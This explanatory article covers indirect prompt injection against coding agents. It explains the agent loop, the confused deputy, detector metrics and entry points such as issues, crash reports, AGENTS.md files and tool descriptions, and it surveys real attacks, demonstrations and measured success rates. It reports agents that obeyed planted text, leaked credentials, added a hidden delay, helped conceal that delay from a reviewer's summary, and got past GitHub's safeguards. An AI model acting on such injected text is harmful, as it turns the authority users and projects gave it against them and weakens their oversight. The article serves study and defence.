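# Prompt injection through retrieved content in coding agents, and how it differs from toxic-content moderation

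## How can text that a coding agent reads become an instruction it follows?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project and acts on it through tools such as file edits and shell commands. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, review proposed changes and sort incoming bug reports. This requires reading a lot of text that somebody else wrote, including source files, documentation, comments and program output. Prompt injection means putting instructions into a model's input to make the model depart from what the people who set it to work intended. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in retrieved content, which is text that the agent reads while working and that the user did not type.

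*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's chat assistant and code-completion engines. At the time, most work on hostile prompts assumed that the attacker was the user. The risk is greater with coding agents because their output includes actions. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) points out that agents on GitHub read text that anyone with an account can write, and that they often have credentials that can change the project, a shell on a build machine, or access to stored secrets.

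Prompt injection is a different problem from toxic content, which AI companies have filtered for years. A content moderation classifier is a model that scores text for categories of harmful language or subject matter, such as threats or hate speech. An injected instruction can be a polite sentence about file names, with none of that content. Whether it does damage depends on who wrote it, which agent reads it and what that agent has permission to do.

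### The agent loop

The model only takes in text and produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else, including assembling the model's input, running its tool calls and enforcing permissions. At the start of a run, the harness joins the system prompt (the application designer's standing instructions, usually with a description of the available tools) to the user's request and converts the result into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model then continues that sequence one token at a time.

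If the continuation is a tool call, such as the name of a file-reading tool and a file path, the harness checks it against the permissions, runs it, and appends the result to the sequence. It then calls the model again on the longer sequence, and repeats this process until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

In symbols, let $c_0$ be the system prompt followed by the request. At step $k$ the model produces an action $a_k$ with probability $P(a_k \mid c_k)$, the harness runs the action and gets a result $r_k$, and the next input is

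$$c_{k+1} = c_k + a_k + r_k$$

where the plus sign means laying one text end to end with another. Each $c_k$ is the agent's context at that step: all the text the model receives, including instructions, files and tool results.

The action depends on the whole of $c_k$, and $P$ has no separate input for instructions, reference material, or the identity of whoever wrote each part. Harnesses normally label where the user's request ends and a tool result begins, but those labels are more tokens in the same sequence, and training determines how much weight the model gives them. Text also accumulates in the context, so a sentence that the agent read at step 3 can still affect its action at step 30, unless the harness has trimmed it.

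### A harmless case

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a maintainer has left a note about testing in the repository.

1. The harness sends the model the system prompt and the request. The model proposes running the tests.
2. The harness runs them and appends the output, in which a date comes out one day earlier than the test expects.
3. The model proposes opening the maintainer's note. The harness reads the file and appends its text. In one sentence the maintainer explains that all tests assume the UTC time zone. In another, the maintainer asks AI tools to add a line to the changelog, the project's running list of changes, whenever they fix something.
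4. The model proposes an edit that sets the test's time zone to UTC, and the harness makes the edit.
5. The model proposes a second edit, a new line in the changelog, and the harness makes that one as well. At this step data has acted as an instruction.
6. The test passes, and the model reports to the user that it has fixed the problem.

Opening the file at step 3 was sensible, since the agent could hardly have fixed the test without reading it. At step 4 the agent used the note as information relevant to the request, as it should. At step 5 it took a new goal from the note, though the user had never mentioned a changelog.

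Steps 4 and 5 look alike to the harness because both are permitted edits to project files. The harness may well have a record of the note's provenance (who wrote it and how it reached the agent), but the tool call at step 5 doesn't include that information and has no field for which sentence in the context caused it.

Most users would be content with the extra line. The loop would have run the same way if a stranger had written the second sentence and it had asked for a weaker security check.

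### Who attacks, who is harmed, whose authority

Greshake and colleagues described the attack as "strategically injecting the prompts into data likely to be retrieved", which lets an adversary affect other people's systems without direct access to them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now the standard reference for terminology. It defines prompt injection as an attack that "exploits the concatenation of untrusted input with a prompt" written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The attack is indirect when the attacker works through "resource control", meaning control over an outside resource that the model consumes while running, and direct when the attacker is the system's primary user.

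That wording may change in the next edition, again titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Hamin (2026) and four co-authors have published a draft, which is open for comment until 18 December 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and includes a new index for them.

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives a model to try to make it produce what its rules forbid. All these attacks use text to steer a model away from its intended behavior, but they differ in who is involved.

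| Attack | Who attacks | Who is usually harmed | Whose authority the attacker uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | People outside the conversation, or the company whose rules the user gets round | The user's own access to the model |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The application's designer or operator | The application's |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | Often the user | The authority that the user or project gave the agent |

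The difference in the bottom row affects what a defender can do. Vassilev and colleagues list monitoring users and banning those whose intentions appear malicious among the responses to direct attacks. But in an indirect attack, the account holder is often the victim and may only have asked the agent to fix a test. Vassilev and colleagues also note that an attacker can hijack an agent to do a malicious task in addition to the one the user set. This happens in the changelog case, where a user who sees the test pass has little reason to look for a second edit.

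The boundaries between these terms are not settled. Willison (2024), a software developer who helped to popularise the term prompt injection, objected that an earlier edition of the NIST report had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of it. The 2025 glossary instead lists jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as separate kinds of "direct prompting attack". The body of the report separates them less strictly, and its section on defending against direct prompt injection includes methods for making jailbreaks harder. A third party can also use jailbreak techniques in text planted in a document, which is still indirect injection if attacks are classified by who carries them out.

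The maintainer's note works by the same mechanism as an injection, but there is no adversary, so it isn't obvious that it counts as one. Nakibly and Babo met this problem when they sorted real examples on GitHub. They count a text as an attack if it aims to turn somebody else's agent against the person or project it works for. By that definition, a project that tells its own agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking. The wording could be nearly identical in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart.

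### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. For example, suppose an office print service can open every file on the company's server. An employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does so because it checks its own permissions instead of the employee's.

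A coding agent that handles public bug reports is in the same position. A stranger can file a report but cannot change the project's code. The agent reads the report and can change the code, because the maintainers gave it that permission for their own purposes. If the stranger's text steers the agent, the stranger in effect gains the maintainers' permissions. The roles reverse when a visitor's agent reads a project's front-page documentation, because the maintainers write the text and the visitor's permissions are at risk.

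For an ordinary program, the fix is well understood. Each request arrives with the identity of whoever made it, and the program checks that person's rights before acting. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that language models do not allow this fix and calls them "inherently confusable". The trace above suggests why. The print service can identify the employee making each request, but at step 5 the harness received a request from the model, which had drawn it from a context containing contributions from the designer, the user and the maintainer.

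### Why the database remedy does not carry over

The term prompt injection dates from 2022 and is modeled on SQL injection, a website weakness that engineers have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to most databases. A badly written site inserts the text from a visitor's search into an SQL command and sends the result to the database. If the visitor typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database may execute it. So far this seems very similar to the maintainer's note, because data and commands share one string and the machine cannot distinguish them.

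Parameterised queries solve the database's version of this problem. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database determines the command's structure from that alone. The visitor's text can then only fill the slot, so even if it contains valid SQL, the database only searches for a customer with that name. This protection does not depend on recognising hostile input, so it also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

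A harness can also put retrieved content into a labelled slot. But the contents of a database's slot never affect which command it runs, and a language model has no equivalent separation. The model has to read the maintainer's note to learn about the time zone, and it processes the note with the same computation as the user's request. As David C puts it, under the hood "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train models to prioritise instructions from the right place, mark which text is data, or scan for injection attempts. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

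Models have nothing like a parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands, so there is no guarantee that they will ignore injected text. A model could obey such text very often or almost never, and only testing can show how often. Even a low rate gives limited reassurance against an attacker who can keep trying.

Unlike a database, which never needs to execute a customer's name as a command, an agent is often asked to do what retrieved content describes. For example, "Fix the problem in this bug report" asks the agent to act on part of a stranger's text. Installation guides and contribution rules consist largely of instructions. So even if an agent could perfectly separate the user's request from everything else it reads, it would still have to work out which of the retrieved instructions the user wanted it to follow.

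SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and few had dealt with the risk, and it took a decade of break-ins to change the defaults. David C warns that the same could happen with generative AI.

### Counting successes and false alarms

No defence is guaranteed to work, so defences have to be judged by measured rates. An injection detector is a classifier trained to recognise text that tries to redirect a model. It gives each item a score and flags those above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

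In a hypothetical week, an agent reads 10,000 harmless items and 20 that carry an injection. A detector flags 100 of the harmless items, a false-positive rate of 1%, and 18 of the attacks, a detection rate of 90%. Even with these rates, only 18 of its 118 alarms, about 15%, are real. If there had been 2 attacks instead of 20, only about one in fifty of the same detector's alarms would have been real.

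A higher threshold might flag only 10 harmless items but catch 12 attacks instead of 18. Because lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the number of false alarms, each figure means little without the other. Researchers therefore either plot one against the other at every threshold, as a receiver operating characteristic curve, or fix one and report the other. "Detection rate at 1% false positives" is the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless items. In the first version of the example, it is 90%.

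Nakibly and Babo encountered the rarity problem in real data. They searched a month of GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained. They read these and found that 116 were false positives, including 53 pieces of ordinary English that happened to match a phrase and 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks. False positives were 94% of the candidates, but the false-positive rate, which divides the 116 by all the harmless items in that month of GitHub text, would be tiny.

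The measure for the agent itself is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the agent follows the injected instruction. If testers plant 50 injections and the agent follows 6, the rate is 12%. The risk also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If the tries were independent, the chance that at least one of ten works would be $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or about 72%. Real tries are seldom independent, because a text that fails once against a model will often fail again. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, would therefore change the text between tries.

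## Where does injected text enter a coding agent's context, and what has it done?

An attacker who wants to steer a coding agent has to put text where the agent will read it. A software project has many such places, which differ in who can write to them. Most of the published cases come from GitHub, where a project keeps its files in a repository. On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature, open a pull request to propose a change, and comment on what others have written. Only the maintainers can accept a proposed change or edit the files themselves, including the README, which is the documentation on the project's front page. Suppliers, the outside parties whose code and tools a project or its developers use, can also write text that the agent reads.

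Nakibly and Babo ask who writes a piece of text and whose agent reads it. Together, the answers usually identify the victim, which is the project for an issue and the visitor for a README. Their study covers only issues, pull requests, comments and READMEs, but the same questions work for the other entry points.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Whose agent usually reads it | Who is usually harmed |
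|---|---|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests, comments | Anyone with an account | The maintainers' | The project |
| Error reports | Anyone who has the application's public reporting key | The application's developers' | The developers and their employer |
| READMEs, source comments | The maintainers | Visitors' | The visitor |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md | The maintainers | Any agent working in the repository | Whoever runs the agent |
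| Dependencies (outside code that a project installs) | The code's publisher | Agents of the projects that install it | Those projects |
| Tool descriptions and tool results | The tool's operator, and often people who send the tool data | Agents connected to the tool | The user who connected it |

Text that appears under a visitor's name on GitHub may be the maintainers' own, because many projects have a template that GitHub copies into each issue or pull request a visitor opens. Nakibly and Babo used language models to find hidden passages that seemed to be aimed at AI agents, and 60% of the items flagged this way contained only template text.

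### What a person sees and what the agent receives

GitHub stores an issue as raw text with formatting marks and renders it as the page that people read. Some of the raw text never appears on that page. Most agents receive the raw text, so a maintainer's agent can read text that the maintainer doesn't see.

On the page, a July 2026 issue in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, looks like an ordinary bug report about access keys that contain special characters. The raw text also includes a message to the agent that the project uses to find duplicate issues. The issue's author named the agent's actual shell tool and told the agent to use it to copy out the token that gives the automated job access to the repository. Nakibly and Babo class this as a real attack, but they recorded what people had posted and did not find out whether Google's live agent obeyed.

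Other hosting sites have the same problem. In July, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, can lead a coding agent to open sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

Closing a malicious issue leaves its text in place, where an agent can still read it. When Nakibly and Babo checked on 10 November 2026, the Gemini CLI issue was still up with its hidden message intact. Of the projects that outsiders had attacked, only Microsoft's wassette had removed the malicious item.

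Hidden text is usually harmless. Many projects use it to coordinate their own agents. For instance, an agent may post a hidden note to mark an issue as taken, so that other agents leave the issue alone. These notes are in public threads, where anyone who can comment can post one that looks the same. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such notes, in 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. An agent that acts on one of these notes without checking who posted it would also act on a stranger's copy. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they did not test whether the agents check who posted a note.

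An attacker doesn't need to hide the injected text. In several of the cases below, anyone who opened the right page could see it.

### Text that anyone can write

Maintainers often run agents on GitHub Actions, a service that starts an automated job when something happens in a repository. A stranger who opens an issue can therefore both start the agent and supply the text it reads, without a maintainer requesting the run.

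In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan demonstrated an attack called "Comment and Control", in which text injected into places such as pull request titles and issue comments caused coding agents to leak credentials. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, and that the attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. In Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, the Gemini agent publicly posted its own access key.

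Google paid a bounty of $1,337 for that report. GitHub had given its agent three extra safeguards, and Guan got past them all: a filter on the settings that the agent could see, a scan for secrets and a network firewall. According to VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, all three companies paid bounties, but none published an advisory or entered the flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Customers normally rely on both to learn that they need to update.

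Private code is another target. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents that reach GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. As Nakibly and Babo summarise, an attacker posts a malicious issue in a public repository, and an agent that reads the issue leaks the contents of private repositories. The agent is a confused deputy, because the attacker exploits the access its user gave it to both public and private repositories.

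A very similar leak turned up a year later in one of GitHub's own products. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes how Noma Security's research team posted an issue in an organisation's public repository and got GitHub's new Agentic Workflows to pull data from the organisation's private repositories. This too was a demonstration, and it required no access to the organisation.

The real attacks in Nakibly and Babo's collection are often cruder, and some are not meant to steal secrets. In July 2026 somebody filed an issue in Microsoft's agent-framework repository with a hidden note that posed as an internal message to the classifier agent that screens new issues. The note said that the issue had already passed review and that the classifier had to let it through. If the classifier obeys such a note, it admits the untrusted input it was supposed to block.

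In a case from September, a small game bot for the chat service Discord turned its users' feature requests into GitHub issues, and the owner had a coding agent implement them. One player requested a new command that would also secretly give that player a million points whenever anybody used it. The request was in plain English and needed no technical trick, because the agent's job was to treat issues as specifications.

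Another account opened the same issue in eleven of its own repositories in June. The issue required agents to endorse and follow the account's projects before working on it. Attackers usually post issues in other people's repositories, but this one owned the repositories and targeted the agents of outside contributors. The kind of page where injected text appears is therefore only a first guide to who the victim is.

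At least one attack through an issue seems to have gone further. The blogger astral100 traces an incident at Cline, an AI coding assistant, to an issue an attacker opened in its repository on 28 January 2026, and describes the result as one bot installing another.

Error reports are less obviously public. Sentry is a widely used service that collects crash reports from running applications. Many come from website visitors' browsers, so the key for sending them is in the website's code, where any visitor can find it. Sentry intends this, and the key only allows sending, but anyone can use it to submit a false crash report. Developers now ask their coding agents to read these reports and fix whatever is wrong.

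Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, published an attack on this arrangement in June 2026 and called it "agentjacking". *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how it works. The attacker sends a false error whose text looks like Sentry's own advice on how to fix it. When a developer asks the agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetches them through MCP and runs the attacker's command with the developer's full privileges. The attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and succeeded in 85% of Tenet's tests. It worked even when the testers had told the agents to ignore untrusted data.

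Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a demonstration that reached beyond the laboratory. It reports that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors "in controlled testing", and it also reports confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Tenet counted 2,388 organisations with a usable key, but this number measures exposure, since an organisation on the list may have no coding agent connected to Sentry.

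The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem, called it "technically not defensible", and declined to fix the underlying cause. Its position has some merit, because its service exists to accept reports from strangers' browsers and Sentry cannot easily tell which crashes happened. Sentry did add a filter that blocks one string, but an attacker can evade it by changing the wording.

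### Text that a project's maintainers write

A README attack requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users, and Nakibly and Babo found only two distinct examples among two million popular repositories. In one, a project's lead developer hid an instruction telling any language model to buy a particular digital token. In the other, a README told coding agents to download, launch and train an AI system from start to finish without asking the user to confirm. Nakibly and Babo count the second as an attack because it removes a check that protects the user, though whoever wrote it may have meant it as a convenience.

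An attacker can also become a maintainer by creating a repository and waiting for visitors. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated this against Claude Code for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. In their demonstration, a developer gives the agent a link to an unfamiliar project and asks it to get the project running.

1. The agent reads the setup notes and installs what they list.
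2. It tries to start the program, which stops with an error message. The message names a setup step that the user has to run first.
3. The agent runs that step, as most developers would.
4. The step gives the attacker remote control of the developer's machine, with the developer's own rights and access to any passwords and keys stored there.

Reading through the repository would not have revealed any malicious code, according to Hall and Engelbrecht. They report no response from Anthropic.

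This is a borderline case of prompt injection. Nothing in the setup notes or the error message is addressed to a model or contradicts the user, and a person who followed the same notes would have lost control of the machine in the same way. The user had asked for a working project, and following its setup notes is a reasonable way to get one. The agent makes matters worse mainly by going through all the steps without pausing, giving the developer no chance to question them. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore want agents to show users everything a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls, before running it.

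Instruction files are a more direct route. AGENTS.md, for example, tells coding agents a project's conventions, such as how to run its tests or format its code. Agents are supposed to follow this file, so an attacker who can change it doesn't have to trick them into treating data as instructions. The maintainers normally control the file, but other people's code may also be able to write to it.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration attack on OpenAI's Codex. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to test them, built a small program that depended on a malicious library the team had written. A developer asked Codex to change the program's greeting. When Codex built the program, the library ran and wrote its own AGENTS.md file into the project. Codex read the file and followed its instructions, adding a five-minute delay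 to the start of the program. The code that NVIDIA shows afterwards still prints the old greeting.

The instruction file, written by a supplier, also directed Codex to add a source code comment asking AI summarisers to leave out the delay. Codex added the comment, and the model that summarised the pull request omitted the delay, so a reviewer relying on that summary would not have known about the change. Because the victim's own agent had written the comment, a check based only on who last edited the file would have found nothing wrong.

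NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that it did not significantly add to the risk from a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the malicious library could already run code in the build environment. But the agent helps conceal the harmful change by including it in a pull request that the developer asked for, with a summary that matches the request.

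### Text and code from suppliers

A real supply-chain attack has since used developers' coding agents. Pillar Security, an AI security company, describes a campaign in which an AI agent broke into the build system of Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner, and stole credentials for publishing software. The agent then published a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. On a developer's machine, the extension started whichever coding agents it could, including Claude, Codex, Gemini and Copilot, with their permission checks turned down as far as possible. It gave them a prompt to collect keys and passwords and send them out.

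The extension started the agents itself, so the attacker's text arrived as the user's request, with no real request to conflict with it. Strictly speaking, this was therefore not indirect prompt injection, and a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved content would still have been exposed. The attacker benefited in a similar way, though, because the developer's own tools carried out the theft and the extension needed little malicious code.

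Tools bring in text in two ways. The first is the description a tool's supplier writes to tell the model what the tool does. These descriptions usually come with the system prompt, so they can influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) calls the abuse of this channel "tool poisoning" and dates a surge in such attacks to 2025, when coding agents adopted MCP. The tool's code can be harmless, so a review of the code alone will miss the attack.

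TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* summarises a walk-through by Microsoft's incident response team of a hypothetical attack on a finance agent through an MCP tool. An outside supplier runs the tool, which adds information to invoices. The tool's visible name and summary stay the same, but its description changes to include an instruction to fetch data on unpaid invoices and attach it to the next call. The user sees the agent finish the task as usual, while the supplier receives the data. A coding agent connected to an outside tool could leak source code or credentials in the same way. Approving the tool only at installation does not prevent this if the supplier can change the description afterwards.

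The second way is through the results a tool returns, which can carry injected text even when the tool's supplier is honest. Sentry passed on false crash reports in Tenet's agentjacking attack, and GitHub passed on a malicious issue in Invariant Labs' demonstration, but strangers had written both. A harness that recorded "this text came from Sentry" would be right about the channel but would omit that anyone on the internet could have written the text. The false crash reports were especially confusing because they imitated the one part of a crash report that Sentry itself writes.

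Other attacks on coding agents don't depend on what the model reads. One is Plugin4Shell, which researchers at Air Security published in September 2026. Coding agents can install plugins, or add-ons, from online marketplaces. To keep a reviewed plugin from changing later, a marketplace ties it to a commit hash, a string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the right snapshot but never checked that they had received it (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute different code, and the agent would report that it had installed the reviewed version.

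As in the worst injection cases, a stranger's code runs on the developer's machine, but here the attacker did not have to manipulate the model. The mistake was in the ordinary software around the model, and one added line corrects it by comparing the installed code with the hash and stopping if they differ. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes. By 21 September Microsoft had not, and Google said it would leave Gemini CLI unchanged because it was retiring the product. Sentry could not add a similar check, because a false crash report has no correct version to compare it with.

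## How common are these attacks, and how often do they succeed?

Published demonstrations show that injected text can take over a coding agent, but researchers usually choose targets they expect to be vulnerable. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often people plant such text where agents will read it, and how often agents act on it. There is one large count of planted text on GitHub. Several measurements of how often agents act on injected text range from under 1% to 84%.

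### What people hide on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 47.6 million older items and comments from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. Of these 142.7 million items, 4.9 million contained text that GitHub does not display. Language models picked out the passages that seemed to address an AI agent, and a further check removed text copied from project templates. The researchers read the remaining 5,251 items themselves and accepted 2,281, or about 16 per million items collected, in 435 repositories.

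The rate on the open web is similar. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports about 15,300 injected instructions at 1.2 billion web addresses, or 13 per million. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, since the study covers instructions to any AI system that reads a page, including some instructions in visible text.

In two thirds of the findings (1,519), projects were coordinating their own agents. Another 374 steered what somebody's AI writes, for example by asking an AI reviewer to comment in Japanese. In 345 cases the text restricted agents, mostly by telling them to leave part of a pull request to a human. Only 43 findings, or 2%, were attacks.

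The rate of findings among new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 per million in June to 15.4 in September, mainly because more projects were coordinating their agents this way. Attacks did not increase over the same months, with monthly counts of 15, 5, 8 and 4. A single account filed eleven of the June attacks on one day.

Forty-three attacks in 142.7 million items is about one in 3.3 million, but this average is a poor guide to the risk to any particular project. Most GitHub repositories have no agent that reads what strangers post, and attackers seem to know which ones do. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. The Gemini CLI repository received four between March and August. In 24 cases the text addressed a specific agent that the project runs, most often the one that sorts new issues, and nine attacks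 showed that the attacker had studied the project's automation. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to make the agent do work for the attacker, and 8 tried to falsify the agent's verdict on an issue or a change.

Some of these attackers may be security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack worked, and several targeted companies that pay bounties for vulnerability reports. The accounts were also not throwaways, with a median age of 2.8 years across the 35 attacks whose author's account still exists. Nakibly and Babo still count these cases as attacks because the services can receive real secrets and the victim cannot tell whether the attacker is a researcher.

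The true number of attacks is higher than 43, by an unknown amount. Nakibly and Babo did not count visible injections, such as an instruction in an issue's title or text. They also left out source code, commit messages and instruction files such as AGENTS.md. They missed many comments because GH Archive now records only a small part of GitHub's activity (about 2% of new issues in August 2026). Reading the candidates by hand removed false alarms but could not recover attacks that the language models had missed.

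Attacks written by a project's own maintainers are also rare. Nakibly and Babo found README attacks in 4 of two million popular repositories, or about one in 500,000. These were two distinct attacks, each of which also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. The rate is higher than among issues, pull requests and comments, but four cases are too few for a firm comparison. Nakibly and Babo found no attacks in the READMEs of another 250,000 repositories, all created in one week of October 2026.

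### Would the real attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 items to five models rather than testing the attacks on anyone's live agent. They told each model to act as the kind of agent the attack targeted. The models could request tool calls, but the tools were dummies that only recorded the request.

Four of the five models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, was the smallest and fastest in the test. It carried out all or part of 8 of the 43 attacks (19%), including half of those that tried to falsify a verdict. Seven of the eight targeted agents that sort new issues. This matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

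The other four models had no failures, but each was tested on each attack only once. A model that follows one attempt in twenty would get through 43 independent attempts without a failure about 11% of the time. Claude Sonnet returned no answer in 16 of its 43 runs and Claude Opus in 22, which stopped the attack but left the maintainer's issue unsorted. In other runs, Haiku and Sonnet often did the legitimate task and pointed out the injection.

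The researchers repeated the test after stripping out HTML comments, which are notes in the raw text that a web page doesn't display. No model carried out any of the attacks. This result follows almost directly from how they chose the attacks, since on issues and pull requests they had searched only HTML comments. Stripping these comments removed every injected instruction in the set, but it would not remove visible ones. It would also delete the notes that projects leave for their own agents.

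The replay only roughly approximates a deployed agent because it uses a dummy tool and allows a single response. It could show only the first step of a multi-step attack, and the projects' real prompts and harnesses may be stronger or weaker than the ones it used.

### Success rates in controlled tests

Because there are so few real attacks to study, most researchers write their own. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one of the broadest tests, combined 40 tasks, such as fixing errors and deploying software, with 56 attack scenarios. The injected text contained instructions to do things like leak credentials, corrupt the project history or create a new administrator account. The agent came across this text while doing its task. It worked in an isolated container through Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness that lets a model issue one shell command per turn. The researchers tested 19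 models without defences, in 26,220 runs.

A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced what the agent did, which gave a mean success rate of 19.6%. Automatic checks for concrete traces, such as a changed credential, gave 15.4%. The 19.6% figure may be too low, because the judge agreed only moderately with human labels and tended to miss successful attacks. However, seven of the 19 models came out before 2025, and excluding them lowers that figure to about 17%.

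The differences between models are larger than either of these corrections. The table shows the commercial models released since 2025, except Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Model | Runs | Success rate, judge | Success rate, automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,599 | 3.2% (cost cap cut runs short) | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,800 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 1,599 | 8.4% | 5.6% |
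| GPT-5.4 | 1,599 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 94 | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 799 | 23.2% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1,599 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 599 | 41.9% | 36.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to be the safest model here, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating its 3.2% rate as evidence of robustness. Its runs stopped early when they hit a spending limit, possibly before the agent could act on the injection.

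A user may not notice an attack when the agent still finishes the job. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a step that the task required, carried it out, and then finished the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of its attacked runs. Every model explicitly refused in 1.0% of runs or fewer. Larger or more capable models were not reliably safer, and GPT-5 did much worse than the small GPT-5-Nano.

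These rates depend on the harness as well as the model. To test the harness's effect, Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had already succeeded and replayed them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, keeping the model and task the same. Of 456 such cases, 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. This figure isn't comparable to the 19.6% above, because it covers only attacks that had already worked once. GPT-5.4, for example, had followed 15.0% of the attacks in this part of the test, and 16.0% of the successes that the researchers replayed worked again in Codex CLI. Multiplying the two suggests that about 2.4% of all the attacks would succeed in Codex CLI. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers did not replay the attacks that had failed the first time, and some of those might have succeeded there.

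The commercial harnesses probably account for only part of the drop. An attack that succeeds once can fail by chance when repeated in the same harness. Some models also struggled to do anything useful in the new setting. GPT-4o-mini completed only about a fifth of the users' tasks in its Claude Code runs, and an agent that cannot do the user's task may be unable to do the attacker's either.

A container also lacks much of what surrounds a deployed agent, such as GitHub's permissions and stored credentials. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran their attacks in live GitHub Actions workflows, creating a new repository for each run and deleting it afterwards. They studied workflows in which an outsider's contribution starts the agent without a maintainer's approval. Agents are common in GitHub workflows. A search in September 2026 found roughly 30,300 workflow files that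 mention Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 that mention Google's. The search doesn't show how many of them run without approval.

Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attack scenarios on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every scenario applied to every agent, so they report 23 combinations, of which 15 succeeded. At least one serious attack succeeded against each provider's agent. The model made a large difference. In a comparison that left out an attack meant only to run up the project's bill, GPT-4o-mini followed all four of the attacks it faced, Gemini 3 Flash followed three of six, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 followed none.

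The researchers ran each scenario five times, and on GitHub all five runs of a scenario always had the same result. But they calculated that, with only five runs, an attack that failed every time could have a true success rate as high as 43%, and one that succeeded every time could have a rate as low as 57%.

Isbarov and colleagues also compared their live results for 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which worked on GitHub, with the predictions of three older test suites that simulate an agent's tools. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 working routes and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. The simulated machines lacked both the credentials stored on a real build machine and the barriers that protect them, so a simulation can make an agent look safer or less safe than it is. The researchers note that the suites were not designed to imitate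 GitHub's build machines.

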